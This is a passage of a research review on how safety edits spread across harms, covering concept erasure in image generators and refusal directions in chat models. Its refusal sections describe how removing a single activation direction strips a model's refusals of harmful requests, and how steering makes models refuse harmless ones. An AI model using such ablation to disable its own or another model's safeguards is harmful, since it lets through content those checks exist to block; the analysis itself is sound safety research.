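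But the average loss was much larger than their matrix would suggest. Accuracy on the preserved concepts fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and on the model that checked the images. Most of the 79 objects have little in common with any one target, so damage to similar objects alone could hardly lower the average this far. Misapplied attributes may explain some of the gap. When a prompt named two objects and gave an attribute to the erased one, the unedited model applied that attribute to the other object in about 35% of images, compared with 52–62% after erasure. An edit can therefore disrupt how a model combines words even when the model can still draw the separate objects.

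The same experiments show that erasing a broad category can miss most of its members. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced vehicles in 92–95% of images, compared with 96% before. Erasing "kitchen" objects worked better, but 59–66% still appeared. If "violence" behaves like "vehicle", erasing the word would leave many fights and shootings untouched, so there would be little reason to expect the edit to affect other harms.

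Concepts can also be close without looking alike. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, a set of more than 100 concepts that includes look-alikes (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles, members of one narrow category (goldfish and guppy), and "binomial" pairs that people mention together (needle and thread). They tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. For look-alikes, a classifier's accuracy on the concepts that had not been erased fell from 85% to 64–66% with four of the methods, and to 83% with UCE. For binomial pairs, it fell from 88.5% to 58–71% with those four, and to 86% with UCE.

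The losses for binomial pairs such as lock and key matter for harmful content because the paired objects share a context, not an appearance. Guns and blood, or drugs and theft, might be linked in the same way. An edit could spread from one harm to another through such associations even if the model had no general representation of harmfulness.

EraseBench includes some sensitive pairs, such as gun and weapon, fight and boxing, blood and veins, and nudity and the Venus de Milo. Most of these pairs are closely related, and in several the second concept is harmless. Amara and colleagues also report the results only as a harmonic mean of three scores, which measure how well the edit removed the target, removed paraphrases of the target, and preserved the related concept. A method can raise that mean by erasing the target more thoroughly or by damaging the related concept less, so the mean can't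 isolate spillover.

Recognition rates don't capture some of the damage. After the team erased "cat", images of the cat's look-alikes fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 on a score for visible distortions, where higher is better. Eleven people then compared pairs of images of unerased concepts from the original model and an edited model. They generally preferred the quality of the originals and found fewer distortions in them. A tiger with a misshapen leg still counts as a tiger in Bui and colleagues' matrix, so image quality may have declined even in some cells that show no change.

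Amara and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage with retain sets, which list concepts the model should keep. Adding unrelated concepts such as house, elephant and boat didn't help. Adding tiger and panther helped preserve concepts close to cat, the erased concept, but as they added more of these close concepts, cats began to reappear. The same conflict follows from the closed-form edit, in which protecting a concept close to the target weakens the change to the target.

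### How much damage overlap makes unavoidable

Wang and colleagues argue that no better algorithm can remove this conflict. Their entanglement coefficient, $\kappa$, is the fraction of a concept's region in activation space that it shares with neighbouring concepts. To estimate it, they run 50 prompts for each concept and record one activation vector per prompt, halfway through image generation. A "dog" vector counts as shared if it is as close to some neighbouring concept's vector as two dog vectors typically are to each other. By this measure, 89% of "dog" vectors and 81% of "horse" vectors are shared. For "horse", "mare" alone accounts for 78%. Unrelated controls such as "cactus" and "jellyfish" add nothing.

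Their theorem links this overlap to damage through three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- $\gamma$ is a ceiling on how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts, on average.
- $L$ is the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change when an activation moves by one unit.

The theorem states that

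$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

The proof starts with a prompt that used to produce the target. The edit must reduce the chance of drawing the target from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$. Since that chance changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, the activation must move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A fraction $\kappa$ of the region also belongs to other concepts, and the edit moves their activations by at least as much there, so their average movement is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$. With the measured value of $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an edit must move the target's activations by about 5.5 units. The bound on the average movement of other concepts is 4.9 units for "dog" and 1.5 for "castle".

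The last step is the weakest, because it treats $\kappa$ as a fraction of the prompts for other concepts when $\kappa$ is a fraction of the target's own region. The two can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues define $\gamma$ as an average over all other concepts with equal weight. Their classifier's vocabulary has 64 concepts besides "dog", and only five of these qualify as neighbours of "dog". Even if every prompt for those five landed in the shared region, they would make up 8% of the prompts, not 89%, and the guaranteed average movement would be about 0.4 units instead of 4.9. The paper states this step as an assumption and says it holds if prompts are spread nearly evenly within each concept's region, but that condition would not make it true.

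The other assumptions are easier to accept, with some reservations. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ by changing the prompt in the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the original and edited models on the same prompt. An edit to later layers might remove horses while barely moving the activations at the layer they measured. The proof also assumes that any prompt that has produced a horse once will always produce one. And $L$ sets only an upper limit on how much a picture can change when an activation moves, so a neighbour's activation could move a long way without making its picture worse. The proof therefore supports a weaker claim, that if an edit must move every activation in the target's region, it must also move the activations of other concepts that lie there.

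For concepts outside the shared region, the theorem gives a lower bound of zero on the damage. Damage of any size is consistent with that bound, so the theorem neither predicts nor rules out that erasing nudity will affect distant harms.

Wang and colleagues applied thirteen methods to five targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a classifier to check both neighbouring concepts and unrelated controls. On average, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of the neighbours' original accuracy. UCE kept 89% of that accuracy but removed the target from only 81% of images. TRUST, which retrains only selected neurons, removed the target from 94% of images and kept 76% of the accuracy. STEREO, which searches for embeddings that bring the target back and then suppresses those too, removed it from 99.8% and kept 18%. Gentler methods also left ways around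 the erasure. For example, a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack could still produce a horse after the edit had blocked the word "horse".

The results for single targets show how far the coefficient predicts the damage:

| Target | Entanglement coefficient | STEREO: neighbours kept | STEREO: unrelated concepts kept | ESD: target removed | ESD: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96% | 96% | 88% | 83% |
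| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60% | 90% | 66% | 87% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75% | 77% | 94.5% | 58% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81% | 64% | 75% | 94% |

With STEREO, accuracy on the neighbours falls as the coefficient rises, from 31.96% for "castle" to 1.81% for "dog". ESD doesn't follow this order, and it preserved the neighbours of "dog" better than those of "castle". It damaged neighbours most when erasing "bear", the target it removed most thoroughly, so the strength of the erasure seems to matter at least as much as the overlap. The choice of method matters more than either. With "castle", SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding during generation, removed the target from 98% of images and kept 98% of the neighbours' accuracy, while STEREO lost two-thirds of it.

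Wang and colleagues added five more targets with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.83. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours that were kept fell steadily as the coefficient rose, but only from 65% to 59%.

They also tested the bound by measuring how far each edit moved the neighbours' activations, which is the quantity the bound is stated in. For STEREO, the five targets implied almost the same value of $L$, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, as the theorem predicts for a method operating exactly at the bound. But they measured the movement at one layer and took the coefficients from another. At the layer where they measured the movement, they estimated coefficients of 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With that layer's coefficients, the implied $L$ ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050, so the targets no longer agree closely. The coefficient also varies during generation. For castle, it is 0.77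 early on, 0.27 halfway through and 0.20 later.

STEREO's effect on unrelated concepts is the most direct evidence about distant spillover. After it erased "horse", the model kept only 27% of its accuracy on controls such as cactus and jellyfish. It kept 38% after erasing "fish" and 32% after erasing "tree", but 96% after erasing "snake" or "castle". These controls do not overlap with the targets, and the losses do not follow the coefficient. General degradation is the simplest explanation, though Wang and colleagues suggest that erasing "horse" also suppressed style features that many subjects share. The other twelve methods all kept more than 85% of the controls' accuracy on average, so erasing a concept does not inevitably damage distant ones.

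The pattern of damaged neighbours and intact controls also appears in newer generators. When ESD erased dog, cat or castle from FLUX, neighbouring concepts kept only 36–41% of their accuracy, while controls kept 95–99%. The same estimator had found no measurable overlap between these concepts in FLUX's T5 text encoder, so a developer who looked only there would have expected no damage. The overlap may arise later in the network, where the model combines text and image information. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this, because their estimate for those layers was near 1 for every pair, even airplane and teapot. None of the experiments tried to erase a harmful concept.

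### What removing nudity does to ordinary pictures

Nudity is the harmful concept that researchers erase most often, and removing it can impair unrelated abilities. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used a range of recent methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the edited models on two benchmarks of ordinary compositional prompts. The methods that erased nudity most thoroughly often made the model worse at counting objects, positioning them relative to each other and matching attributes to objects. Methods that preserved these skills often failed to erase nudity reliably.

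This kind of damage can look like improved safety. A picture of one man pointing a gun at another needs two people, one gun, and the right arrangement of all three. A model that miscounts people or puts the gun on the floor will produce fewer violent images, even if the edit did not change its representation of violence. Researchers could test this explanation with harmless prompts of the same complexity, such as one man handing another a cup. If the model fails on these just as often, the apparent gain in safety comes from general degradation.

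Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that models edited to remove nudity often failed to draw a person at all, even for the prompt "A person". This happened with both STEREO and the method that Bui and colleagues designed to limit side effects. Kim and colleagues confirmed the failures with human annotators and built an automatic score, which checks whether an image generated for "person" matches that word better than it matches any of 80 everyday object labels. Across targets and methods, the score closely matched the human counts (correlation 0.905). They suggest that the text encoder may place concepts that often occur together in overlapping regions, and nearly every nude image in the training data contains a person.

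None of Bui and colleagues' 25 concepts is a person, so their matrix could not have revealed this effect. The effect matters for other harms because pictures of violence, harassment and self-harm almost all contain people, and a model that has trouble drawing people will make fewer such pictures. The harms would appear to share an internal component. In a sense they would, but that component would represent "person" rather than "harmful", so the model would also get worse at drawing harmless scenes with people, such as family portraits and football matches.

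### Erasing one harm and scoring the others

The ideal experiment would repeat Bui and colleagues' matrix with harms in both the rows and the columns. No one appears to have done this for image generators, but some studies cover parts of such a matrix.

*Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) contains a small matrix of this kind within each of three themes: nudity, violence and horror. It reports how completely the erasure of one keyword removed unsafe content from images for another. Part of the violence matrix looks like this, with higher figures for more complete removal:

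| Prompts about | After erasing "violence" | After erasing "weapons" | After erasing "blood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100% | 13% | 33% |
| Fight | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Corpse | 89% | 63% | 74% |
| Weapons | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| Blood | 39% | 17% | 56% |

Erasing "weapons" removed all of the weapons but none of the fights. Erasing "violence" removed 70% of the weapons, while erasing "weapons" removed only 13% of the violence. Corpses disappeared readily whichever keyword the researchers erased, a fragility similar to that of the oboes. The percentages are consistent with 20 or fewer images per row, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 100% and 0% is too large to be chance. If all harms shared a strong component, erasing "weapons" should have removed some of the fights, since weapons are much closer in meaning to fights than to nudity. The matrix does not compare concepts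 across themes, so it has no figure for how erasing "nudity" affects violence.

Tests that cover several kinds of harm mostly use I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). Its seven categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* used ESD to erase "nudity", generated images from the I2P prompts and counted those in which the NudeNet detector found exposed body parts. That count can't show whether erasing nudity also changed the violent or hateful images.

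*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 mainly on prompts about nudity, together with harmless prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts and positions. The Q16 classifier flagged 48.9% of the model's I2P images as inappropriate before the training and 18.07% after it. The rate afterwards was lowest for sexual content, the targeted category, at 11.60%. It was only somewhat higher for self-harm (15.86%) and violence (17.33%), which the training had hardly covered.

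This is the strongest sign so far of spillover between distant harms in an image generator. It fits the idea of a shared component, but it also fits several other explanations. I2P's prompts came from a keyword search of a website, and the keywords for violence include "humiliation" and "suffering". Some images in that category may therefore have contained nudity, and Q16 flags inappropriate content of any kind. Removing the nudity could then have removed the flag without changing how the model draws violence. The training may also have made the model worse at drawing people. The GenEval prompts should have preserved its ability to draw simple arrangements of objects, but perhaps not crowds, faces or struggling figures.

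Another difficulty is that almost half of the original model's I2P images triggered the Q16 classifier, so many prompts may have been borderline, producing a flagged image with one random seed and a clean one with the next. Erasing any concept might change the results for such prompts, just as the model got worse at generating oboes whatever Bui and colleagues erased. A useful comparison would be to train the same model equally hard against something harmless, such as umbrellas, and measure how far the rate for violence falls. Q16 also misclassifies some images.

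Other I2P results don't isolate the effect of erasing a single harmful concept. Gong and colleagues report lower rates across the benchmark's categories, but they erased eleven terms together, including "hate", "violence", "suicide", "nudity" and "blood". Nearly every category contained something they had targeted directly.

A proper matrix would need a separate score for each harm, so that a nude figure in a violent scene counts as both nudity and violence. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) already scores images this way, giving a judge model different instructions for nudity, violence and each of several other harms. The violence instructions distinguish a clear attack or threat from a weak hint of one. Researchers could erase each harm in turn and apply every set of instructions to every resulting image. They would also need harmless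 controls that resemble each harm, such as clothed people for nudity and boxing matches for violence, because the 25 objects in Bui and colleagues' matrix are too different from both.

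## Whether refusals of different harms share one internal direction

A chat model should refuse requests for help with theft and requests for hate speech, although the two subjects have little in common. If one internal direction produces both refusals, training that strengthens it for theft should also make the model refuse more requests for hate speech. Researchers have measured refusal directions in many language models, and their results conflict on whether there is only one.

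### How researchers estimate a refusal direction

A refusal direction, as introduced earlier, is one average activation minus another, with both measured at the same layer and token:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

Here $R$ is the set of refused prompts, $N$ the set of answered ones, and $h(x)$ the activation for prompt $x$. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses this formula. The activation is usually taken at one of the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's words. By that point the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started its reply.

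The claim that refusal depends on a single direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They grouped prompts by content, not by the model's response, and averaged the model's activations separately over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gave a candidate direction at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

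Removing one direction suppresses refusals more completely in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that it cut refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the same kind of edit cut these refusals from 68% to 20%.

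Arditi and colleagues used harmful prompts from four benchmarks covering many kinds of harm, and averaging over this mixture hides the differences between harms. In the earlier model of harm directions, the directions for two categories have a cosine of only 0.5 if their shared and specific parts all have length 1. But averaging ten categories shrinks their specific parts to a combined length of about 0.32, so the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the shared part. The experiment is good evidence that a shared component can control refusals across a mixture of harms, but it couldn't measure how much the harms differ.

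### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked for those differences by computing a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Seven concern harmful or restricted content: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, two mixtures of harms from the benchmarks WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, and a set from XSTest, a benchmark that contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. The other four are unrelated to harm: requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and tasks a text model can't do, such as drawing a portrait.

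The directions found in Gemma 2 9B depended little on which 32 prompts were used to estimate them. The team drew repeated samples of prompts for each of the 11 kinds of harm, and the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every kind. Overlap between samples could have raised the similarity for hate speech, which had only 50 prompts to draw from, but the larger pools gave equally high figures.

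The cosines between different kinds were lower. Part of the full matrix looks like this:

| Refusal direction | Hate speech | Crimes | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice | Incomplete requests | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Crimes | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
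| Professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Mixed harms (WildGuardMix) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.06 | 0.10 |

The refusal directions for hate speech and crimes have a cosine of 0.92, even though the subjects are distant. Repeated estimates of either direction have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, so the two directions differ slightly. Their high cosine is consistent with a large shared component. The cosines between harm refusals and non-harm refusals are mostly around 0.5, which suggests that they may also share something.

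That second similarity may come from the method. For ten of the 11 kinds, the team took the harmless prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool. Subtracting the same average can by itself give unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.5, as the calculation for the 55 harm probes showed. The source of the prompts also seems to matter. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions each come from comparing harmful and harmless prompts within a single benchmark, and their cosines with the four non-harm kinds range only from −0.06 to 0.31. CoCoNot supplied the requests for those four kinds, and the direction for its harmful requests has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with theirs.

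The evidence that different harms have similar directions is stronger. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions have a cosine of 0.63, even though they have no prompts in common. But the similarity varies a lot between harms. The XSTest direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for crimes and only 0.39 with the one for inappropriate topics.

Chance can also produce fairly high cosines at the end of a prompt. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations really use there, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

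$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the main axes of variation. If the activations varied equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, the ratio would be 10. The ratio was between about 9 and 15 at the token just before the reply in four models whose activations have thousands of entries. With the variation concentrated along so few axes, a cosine had to reach 0.41 in OLMo, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama to be in the top 5% of random pairs. Gemma was not among the models, but if it resembles them, a cosine of 0.5 between a refusal of hate speech and a refusal of an impossible task is close to what chance would give, while a cosine of 0.92 is far above that level.

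### Different angles, same effect

Directions that point different ways can still have almost the same effect on behaviour. Joad and colleagues added each direction to Gemma's activations at several strengths and counted refusals:

| Direction added | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
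| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Impossible tasks | 60 | 95% | 69% |

At equal strength, the non-harm directions have a weaker effect. But at strength 60, the direction for treating the model as a person gives nearly the same refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests as the crimes direction does at strength 30. The rates at low strength don't fit the paper's statement that the unsteered model refuses 50% of each set of requests, so the comparison between directions is more reliable than the absolute figures. The incomplete-request direction was also an exception in Qwen 7B, where adding it left both rates near 50%.

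A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse by taking a reading along one direction $w$, of length 1. Adding a unit direction $r$ at strength $\alpha$ raises that reading by

$$\alpha\,(w\cdot r)$$

Only the part of $r$ that lies along $w$ contributes to the effect. If the crimes direction has a cosine of 0.8 with $w$ and the direction for treating the model as a person has a cosine of 0.4, the person direction needs twice the strength for the same effect. The two directions can also be nearly perpendicular to each other. Even when two directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with $w$, the cosine between them can be anything from −0.02 to 1.

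Removing a direction works differently from adding one, because removal can take away only what the activation already contains, and stronger removal cannot make up for a direction's poor alignment with $w$. Directions that are interchangeable when added may therefore have different effects when removed. In Gemma, removing one harm-derived direction eliminated nearly all refusals of hate speech and crimes but left 34–45% of the non-harm refusals in place.

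The part of each direction that doesn't lie along $w$ seems to affect the wording of the refusal. When the team added the incomplete-request direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it couldn't understand the question. All of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI when the team added the direction for treating the model as a person, whatever the request, while 88% cited safety or ethics with the crimes direction. Counting refusals alone would not reveal these differences.

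### What the directions have in common

Joad and colleagues also broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of a few features from a large fixed set, each with its own direction. The one for Gemma has 16,384 features at each layer. For each kind of refusal, the team ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features produced much the same trade-off as before, while random features had much weaker effects.

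They then compared the top 1,000 features for all 11 kinds of refusal, and most pairs of lists shared more than 800. From this they conclude that refusals share a core of features, with smaller sets specific to a subject or style. They put the core at 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, but it can't be that large. Any feature on all 11 lists is also shared by every pair of lists, and some pairs share only 731 to 787.

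Even the pairwise overlaps may overstate how much the refusals share. Few features are active on any one prompt, so many of the 1,000 features in each list may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If the ranking always orders tied features the same way, the same features will fill the bottom of every list. The experiment with the top ten features doesn't have this problem.

It is also unclear what the common features represent. The team had GPT-4 label them from the prompts on which they were most active. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for harmful content when the examples came from the combined data, but as requests for an unsupported medium when they came from the non-harm categories. The feature may represent a reason to decline rather than harm, or the labels may depend on the examples. Joad and colleagues cite Yeo and colleagues (2025), who found separate sets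 of features for harm and for refusal, and Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. Such backup features would make removal experiments underestimate each component's contribution.

A second line of evidence suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones, with little change to its harmless answers. They then looked for several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination of the form

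$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

has the same properties, provided at least one weight is above zero. The combinations form a concept cone. The team found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew.

A single reading along $w$ could explain part of this result. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with $w$, so adding any of them would raise the reading. But removing one from an activation that lies along $w$ would lower the reading by only 20%, which may be too little to stop a refusal.

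The team also tested for separate mechanisms more directly. They first found that removing one direction weakened the activations along a perpendicular direction in later layers, because those layers transform the activations nonlinearly. They then searched for directions whose removal leaves the activations along the others almost unchanged at every layer. They found several, each of which affected refusal more than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once had a larger effect.

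These separate mechanisms needn't correspond to separate harms. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same mixture of harmful prompts in every search, so they may have found several mechanisms for refusing the same request rather than one for theft and another for hate speech. If every harm uses all the mechanisms, strengthening any of them to suppress one harm would still make the model refuse more requests involving other harms.

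### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The usual "refusal direction" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so this direction may represent harm, refusal or both. Joad and colleagues separated the two using harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused. They subtracted the average for answered harmless prompts from the average for refused harmless ones, which gives a refusal direction that doesn't depend on harm. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.10, even though both subtract the average for answered harmless prompts. Repeated estimates of the new direction had a cosine of 0.77 with each other, so noise can't explain the low similarity. The usual direction therefore seems to track harmful content more than refusal, although adding it does make a model refuse.

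In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed that models handle harm and refusal in two steps. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), they measured harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at the closing markers that follow it. To tell the two apart, they asked models whether a request could cause harm and required the answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model judge a harmless request harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it decline without changing its judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues say that when they didn't require those answers, the model sometimes declined and sometimes still answered something like "No".

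If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could represent harms differently when it recognises them and still refuse them in the same way. Information about the type of harm remains at the end of the prompt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations at the last token to distinguish ten categories of harm. On average, it scored a prompt from a given category above one from outside it 94% of the time, compared with 50% after shuffling the labels. Some of that accuracy may come from vocabulary, since *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* warns that superficial wording can inflate such scores. That study also followed the directions for different harms during a model's training and found that they occupied a shared but structured space rather than converging on one direction.

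### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested whether the category-specific part of a harm signal affects behaviour by itself. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, matching the harmful and harmless versions in topic and sentence form. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. Each category has its own harmless prompts, which avoids the shared subtraction that affects Joad and colleagues' cosines. At a given layer, they computed a general harm direction from a mixture of all the categories and projected it out of each category's own direction. The remainder is perpendicular to the general harm direction at that layer.

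They added each remainder to the activations for harmless requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models. Those for malware, fraud and economic harm had little or no effect. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

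The effect on refusals varied more across models than the effect on harm judgements, and the two didn't always match. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1%. A model can therefore judge many more requests harmful without refusing many more of them, which supports the idea of two steps.

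These remainders may still contain the topic of the harm. For example, a request for a pornographic screenplay is paired with a harmless request for a romantic drama, so subtracting one from the other leaves sexual content behind. Adding that content to a harmless request could make the request look sexual, and the model might then call it harmful for that reason. These two tests also had no random directions for comparison.

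In a third test, Park and colleagues did compare remainders with random directions. They added a remainder, the part of one harm's direction that is perpendicular to general harm, at one layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers aligned with general harm. Most remainders increased the alignment more than the average of five random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm. A change specific to one harm can therefore become a change in general harm at later layers. This is a possible route for spillover that can't be detected from the cosine at the layer where the remainder is added, which is exactly 0. The clearest results come from large changes, equal to 60% of the activation's length, so smaller edits may have weaker effects.

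### What triggers a refusal

Reblitz-Richardson asked what information the refusal decision depends on. The main experiment gave OLMo 3 7B matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Copying the activations of one request into the other shifts the model's internal reading for refusal, and copying only part of them shows how much that part contributes. For 42 pairs, the harm direction alone reproduced about 33% of the full shift. Sixteen directions for moral content reproduced 24% of it, but 66% of the corresponding shift for moral judgement.

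Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal rather than on the model's wider moral knowledge. The difference between refusal and judgement is uncertain because the 95% interval for a related comparison runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment also measured internal readings rather than refusals. The harm direction explains only about a third of the shift. Some of the rest could come from information specific to each kind of harm, which would limit how far the effects of changing the harm direction could spread across harms.

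Results differed in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the shift in refusal and the harm direction reproduced 59%. The result for Qwen was inconclusive. So even if several harms lead to one refusal step, the information that triggers it may differ between models.

Comparisons with random directions changed the interpretation of two of these experiments. Any large enough change to an activation can disturb a model, so an effect is specific to a direction only if random changes of the same size don't produce it. Adding the harm direction first reversed 23% of Llama's judgements about whether requests were harmful. When the author repeated the test at the same strength as a set of random directions, the harm direction reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". Evidence that the harm direction changes such judgements therefore rests on Qwen 2.5 14B,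 where it reversed 33%. The repeated Llama test also weakens confidence in the Llama results from Park and colleagues, who used a similar question and an earlier version of the model.

In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, inserting an argument that a request was harmless moved the activations away from the refusal direction. But they moved as far along about one in five random directions, so this shift is weak evidence. The model's behaviour is better evidence, since it then answered six of ten requests it had previously refused.

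Another control gave evidence that the effect was real. Removing any one of five random directions from OLMo's activations changed none of its decisions on 100 harmful requests, while removing the direction for moral judgement led to 12 more refusals.

### What measured angles can predict

Angles between refusal directions are a reasonable guide to which kinds of refusal are related. In Gemma, the directions for harmful content are closer to one another than to most non-harm directions, and they have stronger effects at the same strength. Among the harm directions, the angles are a much weaker guide. In the study by Joad and colleagues, the professional-advice direction has the lowest cosine of the harm directions with the mixed-harm direction from WildGuardMix, at 0.51. But at strength 30 it made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the mixed-harm direction.

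The result also depends on where researchers measure. In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.98 between the harm and refusal directions at the end of the user's request, where overlapping sets of prompts define both, and 0.49 during the model's written reasoning. *HARC* (2026) also describes a fine-tuning method that deliberately links the two directions, so angles measured before such training may not hold afterwards.

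If a model uses one refusal reading for every kind of harm, training it to refuse one harm can make it refuse others. Suppose it refuses any request whose reading exceeds 5. A theft request reads 4.5, a racist joke 4.6, a question about killing bed bugs 3 and a bread recipe 0, so the model answers all four. A developer then trains it to refuse the theft request. If the training raises only the reading for theft, nothing else changes. If it raises every reading by 1, the model also refuses the racist joke but still answers the other two requests. If it raises every reading by 2.5, the model refuses the question about bed bugs too. The spillover from theft to racist jokes doesn't depend on any similarity between the topics, so it could happen even if their embeddings were perpendicular.

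This example predicts that spillover will be largest for requests the model was already close to refusing, whatever their subject. The amount of spillover also depends on whether training can change the refusal step without changing much else. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* casts doubt on whether it can. In five open models, the parts of the network that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and the study found no part that governed safety alone.

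Researchers could use refusals unrelated to harm to tell which component training has changed. After training a model to refuse requests for help with theft, they could test it on requests for racist jokes, questions that only sound harmful, and ambiguous requests that it might answer or decline for lack of information. If it declines more of all three, the training has probably strengthened refusal itself. If it declines more requests for racist jokes but treats the ambiguous requests as before, a shared harm signal is the better explanation.

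## Suppressing harmful answers in one category and testing the others

The ideal experiment for language models, as for image generators, would suppress one harm at a time and test all the others. Zhang and colleagues used training questions that mix many harms, so their experiment does not meet this standard. A newer experiment keeps the categories separate and removes weights instead of training the model.

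### Six ways to train on the same 100 questions

Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, used a random 100 for training and kept the rest for testing. Each training request came with a harmful answer, written by a language model without safeguards, and a refusal written by GPT-4o. The team added a retain set of 1,000 harmless conversations and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in six ways:

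- Refusal training uses only the refusals, not the harmful answers.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The team ran a gentle version and a strong one.
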